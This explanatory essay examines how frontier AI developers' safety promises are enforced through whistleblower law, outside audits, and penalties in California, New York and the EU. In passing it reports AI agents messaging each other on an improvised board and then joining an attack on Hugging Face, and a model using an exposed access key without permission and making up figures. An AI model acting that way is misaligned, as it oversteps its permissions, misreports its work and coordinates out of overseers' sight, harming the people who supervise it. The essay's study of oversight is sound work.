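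SB 53 lets some employees bypass management. A developer may not stop or punish a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law or a serious danger to the public. The employee can report to California's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, a court order and legal costs, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. That would bring the monitor to the attention of Larch's board, but possibly not until after the release.

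Covered employees are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety incidents. Larch's testers and the engineers who built the monitor would probably qualify. A contractor, or a saleswoman who overheard the plan to release the model without the monitor, probably wouldn't. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law to the government, so the saleswoman would have some protection once Larch had released the model and broken its framework. But in mid-May, when a report could still prevent the release, Larch hasn't yet committed a breach, and she isn't covered for reporting the danger of one.

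Even the testers might hesitate, because the danger has to involve a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. A tester can't be sure that a court would count a leaky exploit monitor as such a risk. It is too early to know how many employees have used the law. The attorney general's first annual summary of their reports is due in 2027, according to ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025).

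Employees also have to recognise a danger before they can report it. In May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but nobody understood what this meant. In early July, OpenAI accidentally wiped the board while rebuilding the service after a crash. Some of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The clearest case of a disclosure changing a company's conduct came in May 2024, when the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, had refused to sign. Within days, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former employees from the promise. The disclosure didn't stop the release of any model,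 but it made speaking out much less financially risky for others.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Several former employees of AI companies then spoke about their own departures, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. The same month, OpenAI began to publish cases of misbehaving models sooner, including some it hadn't yet fixed. In one case, a model used an exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures it wanted and made them up. Coxon's resignation may have added to the pressure on OpenAI to do this, but the company was also still answering for the Hugging Face attack.

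Kokotajlo and Coxon both got their results by going public. SB 53 doesn't list journalists or the public among those to whom a covered employee can safely report, so a Larch tester who went public would need protection from another source.

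## What can outside auditors establish, and who pays them?

An outsider with access to a developer's records can discover a broken safeguard without waiting for an employee to risk her job by reporting it. But developers have mostly asked outsiders to test models or comment on reports, and have seldom let anyone check whether they stayed within their own limits.

### Testing, reviewing and auditing

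In a model test, outsiders get access to a model and find out what it can do. In a review of a risk report, they read the company's argument that its models are safe enough and judge whether the evidence supports it. In a compliance audit, they compare what the company did with what it had promised.

At Larch, testers could attack the exploit monitor and count how many attempts get through. Reviewers could judge whether Larch's evidence shows that identity checks make up for the gaps. A compliance auditor would check whether Larch had a working monitor on 1 June, as its framework required. A company can do well on one check and badly on another. xAI's coding model broke a limit but probably did little harm. A developer could also release something dangerous while keeping to its limit, if that limit were very weak.

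When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it the finished model, a "railfree" version and the model's raw chain of thought (the text a model writes while working towards an answer). OpenAI also updated its answers to METR's questions about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and told readers that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A test like this can reveal a dangerous ability, but not whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the model before release.

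METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. METR (2025) first assessed a pilot report in October 2025. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to sabotage the company's work. METR read the unredacted version and judged in its full review (2026) whether Anthropic had good reasons for its cuts to the public version.

METR's May review (2026) was harsher. It covered the part of Anthropic's February risk report on AI that automates AI research, and concluded that the report didn't "adequately support" its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. Any expert could have made some of these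 criticisms from the public text. But METR had also seen five redacted passages, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, 2026), so it could rule out that the redacted passages made the argument adequate. METR had no power to make Anthropic act on its opinion.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed plan for full audits. Miles Brundage works at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants the law to require audits of all frontier developers. His co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the work first-hand and would get more of it if governments adopted the plan.

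Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can mislead people about everything else. A company might guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a version with fewer safeguards, loosen a filter a week after the audit, or protect its customer service but leave the model's weights easy to steal. Auditors would look at the company's models and software, its computing hardware, and how it makes decisions. They would include hardware because chips that the company can't account for may have run a training job it didn't disclose.

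The plan covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, the auditor would check the company's factual claims, then compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

Audits differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels.

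| Level | Time and access | A conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of a model, some internal documents, interviews with key staff | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
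| 2, moderate | Months; a partial view inside the main systems, samples of training logs, records of decisions, interviews across the company | The company's test results hold up when repeated, and it followed its release procedure for this model | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to models, staff and relevant messages, with continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
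| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, surprise inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions even if it was trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, Larch could state in writing that the monitor works, and the auditor would largely have to believe it. At level 2, the auditor would rerun the tests, read the release checklist and interview the engineers. Level 2 is the lowest level at which an outsider can say with some confidence that a developer kept a limit. At level 3, the auditor would already be watching in May, when the engineers reported the delay.

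Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January 2026 they expected level 2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, but only with heavy investment. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

Two of their proposed rules would be especially useful for enforcing limits. An audit's conclusion would lapse when the company changed something the conclusion depended on, so Larch couldn't pass with a working monitor, switch it off and still rely on the audit. And if a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise, a company with something to hide would do better to refuse.

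### Outsiders inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face and published reports in August 2026. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents had exchanged, which it could hardly have done without the company's records. It also had help from people who knew the systems. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, three OpenAI safety researchers were closely involved with METR's report, and OpenAI later fired them, ostensibly for sharing information improperly in an outside collaboration. OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the firings give the researchers' colleagues reason to tell the next outside investigator as little as they can.

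Amodei's September essay promised a more lasting arrangement in which evaluators work inside Anthropic with roughly the access of an employee. The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

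METR's arrangement, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is considerably better. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems much like that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

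So far only METR has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier can investigate only narrow questions and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He is probably right if they try to assess everything Anthropic does. A small team is less of a problem for checking a specific limit, since two people with the test results could establish in a few days whether Larch's monitor works.

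OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give less access. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models might secretly work against the company and whether the company would notice. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which should make a refusal embarrassing.

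METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a narrower assignment than the one it proposed. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its work is closer to consulting than to auditing. Transluce will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses.

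Zvi welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's evaluators. The four assessors can't read OpenAI's internal chat, and the company limits which employees they can talk to. None of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The closest is Transluce's second assignment, planned for early 2027, which would include information on how test results affect release decisions. METR could ask that question at Anthropic now, because its assignment there covers the company's practices.

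### Laws that would require an audit

In September, six large AI and chip companies signed an accord with President Trump that provides for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, as AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes, so a company can dismiss an auditor it dislikes.

Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, described this requirement as the bill's main difference from the laws in California and New York. A yearly audit can deter a breach, but it will rarely stop one that is already under way. If the law had applied to Larch, an auditor would probably have discovered the missing monitor some months after the release.

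Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with the auditors themselves. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors, a way to report their misconduct, and a ban on taking a job with a company soon after auditing it. SB 813, in its original form, would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over harm. That protection would encourage developers to volunteer for audits, but it would also give them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

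The most ambitious proposal is the federal FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It provides for two separate checks. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, a developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a framework, comply with it and undergo a compliance audit every year. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, which is a private body with a federal licence.

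The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praises the bill, says the compliance auditor would certify that the company follows its framework, while the verifier would judge whether the framework is good enough. Verifiers could see unredacted records at any time. PolicyRisk, which summarises bills, reports that verifiers would make an assessment at least every six months and the company would have 14 days to respond. The government could revoke a verifier's licence if it misrepresented its findings or lost its independence. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

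Suppose Larch were large enough to need a verifier and replaced "a working exploit monitor" with "appropriate safeguards" in May. The compliance auditor might have to accept the new wording, but the verifier could still call the safeguards inadequate. The verifier's standard would be loose, though, because under the bill it would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the bill's threshold for a catastrophe is about as high as SB 53's. Larch could point to large benefits, or argue that an unreliable monitor would lead to many small thefts but no catastrophe.

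The bill hasn't become law and probably won't in this form. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. On 19 November, Trahan instead published an outline of a revised version. The original would bar states from adding their own audit rules for catastrophic risk, which would threaten the Illinois law. The revision would override only weaker state laws. A week later, Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) found no bill text for the revision.

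Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January lapses. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Ted Lieu, a Democratic leader in the House, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

In MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. Brundage and colleagues reply that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and they want private auditors to work under public supervision. Clearances matter most in testing for nuclear and biological weapons risks, where an auditor may not be allowed to see the information needed to write a good test, and much less in checking whether a company followed its own release procedure.

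### The Gujarat experiment

Under most of these arrangements, the company chooses and pays its auditor. Financial auditors have worked this way for decades, with some major failures. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001. In 2000, the firm earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron. A partner who refused to sign the accounts would have put both sources of income at risk.

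The best evidence on how to fix this comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required many plants that could pollute heavily to hire outside auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants for two years, and described the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

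A lottery placed about half of the plants in the new system, and the rest kept hiring their own auditors. In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

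Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, as if they had picked numbers that would pass. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly when the plant wasn't paying them, so the problem with the old system was the incentives more than the kind of people who became auditors.

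Plants in the new system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Honest reports had this effect because the regulator could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity. The experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or repeat measurements, because the researchers introduced all three together.

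### From hundreds of plants to a handful of developers

Central payment would be easy to copy. If five developers each needed a level 2 audit costing $1 million a year, a levy of $5 million a year would pay for all of them. The largest developers under the FRONTIER Act each spend at least $10 billion on AI over three years, so each one's share would be at most about 0.03% of its average yearly AI spending. The act instead requires each developer to hire its own verifier, and relies on licensing rules and an annual report by Congress's audit office to keep verifiers independent. Brundage and colleagues consider payment by the audited company a serious problem. They wanted progress on alternatives by the end of 2026, and would already require someone else to pay for level 3 audits.

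The small number of developers makes independence harder in other ways. In other industries, auditors often have to avoid earning more than 10% or 15% of their fees from one client. An AI auditor with no other business and equal fees from each client would need seven clients to stay below 15%, but perhaps only five companies would fall into the FRONTIER Act's top tier. Even if the auditor worked for all five, each would supply a fifth of its income. A central fund would remove this direct dependence, since no developer could cut its own auditor's pay, but individual auditors could still hope for a job at one of the five.

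Random assignment requires interchangeable auditors. Any competent engineer can measure smoke, but SecureBio's biologists can't do Goodfire's work on the insides of models. A public body could choose the lead auditor by lottery and let it hire specialists, which would at least stop Larch from picking the most agreeable firm. The public body would also have to exclude people with a stake in the company. Many experts on frontier AI used to work for developers and still hold shares, so Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they audit and require other team members to disclose theirs.

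Repeat measurements are best at catching dishonest auditors who do many audits. Suppose inspectors recheck one in five audits at random and always recognise a false one. An auditor who falsifies ten audits has an 89% chance of being caught at least once, because 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. An AI auditor who has only two clients and falsifies both audits has a 36% chance. To catch that auditor as reliably as the first, inspectors would have to recheck most AI audits, which would be feasible because there are so few.

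They would also have to recheck facts rather than judgements. An inspector can rerun a test on a saved copy of Larch's model and compare the scores, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether Larch's safeguards "sufficiently" reduce a risk. The Gujarat result therefore applies most directly to facts such as test scores, dates and whether a safeguard was switched on, which are also what a compliance audit mainly needs.

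A bigger difference is that AI auditors depend on developers for access as well as money. A factory inspector can see smoke without the owner's cooperation, but an evaluator that loses a developer's goodwill may lose its only access to the evidence. Some non-profits would pay for their own work inside Anthropic, but they would still need the company to let them in. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came out of a pilot with four companies, in which METR avoided inviting comparisons between them. According to a reader's summary of one of the report's footnotes, the companies could withdraw without an announcement, and METR objected to redactions only when it had strong reasons. METR stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure rules. Paying METR from a central fund would not have changed the pilot's terms. Only a legal right of access, like the one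 the FRONTIER Act gives verifiers, would let an auditor publish a damaging report and still be sure of access the following year.

### What is a pass worth if the standard is weak?

Even an honest auditor can certify only what the standard requires, and a framework that requires only "appropriate safeguards" is easy to satisfy. A clean audit might do harm, because customers could take it as proof that the model is safe. Stelling and colleagues gave existing frameworks low scores, so this problem would be common if audits started now.

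An audit against a weak standard can still settle some disputes. When OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, outsiders could see only the results it chose to publish. An auditor could have examined the unpublished results and checked whether anyone had interpreted the rule as OpenAI did before it needed that interpretation for this model. Auditors might also push companies to write clearer promises, since nobody can check a vague one, but a company that fears failing an audit could just as easily make its promises vaguer.

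It would be better to have someone other than the developer write the standard. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private non-profit, writes the accounting rules that companies' auditors apply, and the Securities and Exchange Commission makes listed companies follow them. Since 2002, a compulsory levy on those companies has funded the board, so a company that dislikes a rule can't withhold its contribution.

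The board's independence has limits. In 1993 it proposed that companies count employee stock options as an expense, which would have reduced many companies' reported profits. Technology companies lobbied hard against the proposal, and in 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 to condemn it. The board instead let companies disclose the cost in a note to their accounts. It did not issue a rule requiring them to deduct the cost from profits until 2004, after Enron's collapse had changed the politics. A board for AI standards would probably face similar pressure over any rule that delayed a profitable model. Still, companies had to defeat the accounting rule in public, which took much longer than the afternoon Larch would need to change its framework.

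AI auditors also lack the agreed measurements that accountants have. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that no widely accepted and sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI exist yet. The standard they cite most, AEF-1, covers how evaluators should work, including their independence and freedom to choose methods, but doesn't specify how many attacks an exploit monitor must stop. A standards board could begin with requirements that experts already know how to check, such as naming a test and a passing score for each safeguard before release. It could add minimum scores as the evidence improved.

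Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed a more flexible system in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to hire one, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers resemble these private regulators. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, supports the act because competing verifiers could improve their methods faster than Congress can change a law.

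Competition could also reward leniency, since the companies are the customers. Clark and Hadfield propose that the government measure results and take away the licence of a private regulator whose clients do badly. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents to compare, but it would work poorly for catastrophes. Suppose a lax verifier leaves its clients with a 2% chance of a catastrophe each year and a strict one leaves them with 0.2%. After ten years, the lax verifier would have an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 98% for the strict one. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers on smaller failures, such as missing a universal jailbreak that someone else found the following week.

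## Which public authorities can act, and with what penalties?

Auditors can report that a developer broke a limit, but only a public authority can fine it. California has had this power since January 2026 and the European Union since August 2026. New York will have it from 1 January 2027. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is very little for a large developer, while the EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Older laws against deceiving the public also cover safety promises, including those in documents that no AI law requires.

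### How California makes a framework binding

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. A developer is large if it has trained or begun to train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), notes that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", so the company still sets its own limits.

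Suppose Larch is large enough for SB 53 to apply, and it releases its model on 1 June without the exploit monitor. By that date, it must publish a report on the model summarising its risk assessments and the other steps it took to fulfil its framework. Larch could admit in the report that the monitor doesn't work, which would give the state its evidence. It could say nothing about the monitor, but the state could then argue that the report was incomplete. Or it could falsely claim to have followed its framework.

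SB 53 bans frontier developers of any size from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk extends beyond the framework the law requires and can reach voluntary policies. If Larch promised a working monitor in a separate, voluntary policy and left the promise online after deciding to release without one, California could argue that the policy had become misleading. It would have to show that the missing monitor affected a catastrophic risk.

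Both bans exempt a company's good-faith statements if they were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption doesn't cover a breach of the framework itself. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI could plead good faith if California accused it of misdescribing its compliance. But if a court found that the framework required the missing safeguards, an honest misreading wouldn't by itself excuse OpenAI for leaving them out.

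Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can owe a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, makes a banned statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. An earlier draft of the bill set the maximum at $10 million.

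SB 53 gives no official the job of routinely checking whether developers comply. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers write these documents themselves, and the public can't obtain them under the state's records law. The legislature also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

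The attorney general can investigate when he suspects a breach. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reported that his office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". These hires would help him understand Larch's test results, but he would still need a reason to request the results.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow. Most of the events it covers involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law didn't cover the July attack on Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

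Outsiders can notice a breach most easily when a company fails to publish something. In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

### New York's version

The original version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as RAISE, banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York could therefore have acted against a dangerous model even if the developer had kept every promise. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor negotiated amendments and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible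 AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such ban. Like California, New York will require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

Under New York's amended RAISE Act, the attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The original maximums were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The act doesn't let private parties sue for violations.

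New York will still require somewhat more than California. A developer must describe its practices "in detail" and report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. A new state office called DIGIT, inside the Department of Financial Services, can write rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Developers must fund the office in shares that the department sets, so a company can't cut off its funding in response to the office's questions. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has also founded a research centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced models and help DIGIT review frameworks. California has no comparable reviewer under SB 53.

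RAISE also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with DIGIT. This is a registration rule, not a power to halt a release. Larch could file a statement disclosing its owners and contact details, then release the model without the monitor. The penalty for not registering is $1,000 a day plus any unpaid contributions, so a year without registering would bring $365,000 in daily penalties. A state spokesperson wouldn't explain to reporters how New York would act against a company that refused to register.

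By late November 2026, New York had opened its registration portal and its attorney general had announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. In September, Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was considering requiring emergency shut-off mechanisms. California published recommendations for safety standards, continuing oversight and emergency powers on 18 November, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026). Neither the shut-off requirement nor California's recommendations had yet become law.

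### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Following the Code of Practice is one way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter promises to write and follow a safety framework, to go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable by criteria it has set in advance, and to give the AI Office a report on each model. Companies can choose not to sign, but they must still meet the act's requirements. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office expects companies to sign the code or comply in another way.

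If Larch weakened its framework before the release, California would have to judge the company by the new text. The AI Office could still decide that identity checks don't reduce the risk enough, because the act itself requires Larch to reduce it. Any fine would be for violating the act, so Larch could break a promise that went far beyond the act's requirements without necessarily owing anything.

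The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. That wouldn't stop Larch from selling the model elsewhere.

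The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August. In some, it asked developers about security, outside evaluations and how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In each request, the office must set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers aren't enough, it can test the model itself. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which a Larch engineer could use to report the monitor.

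In October, the European Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the EU AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews connected the requests to the summer's attacks by the companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The office had found that the documents the companies voluntarily disclosed were insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the attack on Hugging Face happened during a test and involved an unreleased model, while the act mainly regulates models on the European market.

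A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, may matter more for usage policies because it requires online services to enforce their own terms diligently. In August the Commission put ChatGPT under the act's stricter rules for very large services, which carry fines of up to 6% of global revenue (The Irish Times, *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime*, 2026). OpenAI has until the end of December to comply. If OpenAI's terms banned political campaigning and it knowingly ignored a campaign manager who was a paying customer, the Commission could ask whether it was enforcing those terms as the act requires.

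### When a broken promise is a deception

American authorities could act against misleading safety promises before any state had an AI safety law. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under the commission's long-standing test, a company deceives consumers if it says or omits something likely to mislead reasonable people about a matter important to their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

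States have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' report on the state's November lawsuit, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta warned AI companies that "all consumer protection laws apply", The San Francisco Standard reported. These laws cover voluntary policies as well as compulsory ones, and they aren't limited to catastrophic risks.

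A company that breaks a promise hasn't necessarily deceived anyone, and Larch may have meant what it wrote about the monitor in its framework. The case for deception begins in mid-May, when its managers decide to release the model without the monitor and leave the promise on the website. A hospital that buys the model in June could reasonably believe that Larch has a working monitor. Larch might reply that hardly any customers read safety frameworks, or that it had reserved the right to amend its policy. These defences would be much weaker if its sales staff had used the promise to win the hospital's business.

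The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception under Section 5, but it can obtain an order that tells the company what to do, and then seek penalties if the company disobeys. In 2012 it put Facebook under such an order for breaking promises about privacy, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. If Larch were under a similar order, it would also need the commission's agreement to change the wording.

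### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 gives no official the power to fine a company for ignoring it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls and outside auditors. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). It could still matter in a deception case, because a company that told customers it was following the accord while refusing to admit auditors would be making a false claim.

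The table shows what each authority can do about a broken limit in December 2026, or from January in New York's case.

| Authority | Investigate | Sue | Fine | Halt a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general | Can subpoena a company | Yes, under SB 53 and general law | Through a court: up to $1 million per SB 53 violation | Can ask a court under general law |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports and risk summaries | No | No | No |
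| New York's DIGIT | Receives reports and can write rules | Can refer reports to the attorney general | $1,000 a day for registration failures | No, if the developer has registered |
| New York's attorney general | Yes | Yes | Through a court: up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation | Can ask a court under general law |
| The EU's AI Office and the Commission | Can demand documents and test models | Don't need to | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict a model in the EU |
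| US Federal Trade Commission | Can demand documents | Yes, over deceptive or unfair practices | Mainly for violating an earlier order | Can seek an order against the practice |
| White House, under the accord | No | No | No | No |

### Are the penalties large enough?

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic condition for deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, p the chance that it is penalised and F the size of the penalty. A company that cares only about money will keep the rule if

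p × F > G.

In September 2026, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $70 billion a year, an unaudited figure. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every seven and a half minutes. A fine at the EU's 3% rate would be $2.1 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

Larch would gain about $40 million by releasing on 1 June instead of waiting for the monitor. A single $1 million fine wouldn't deter it even if the fine were certain, and in practice the chance is much lower. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the breach comes to light, a 50% chance that the authority then sues, and an 80% chance that it wins. The chance of a penalty is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 20%, so the penalty would have to exceed about $200 million to deter Larch.

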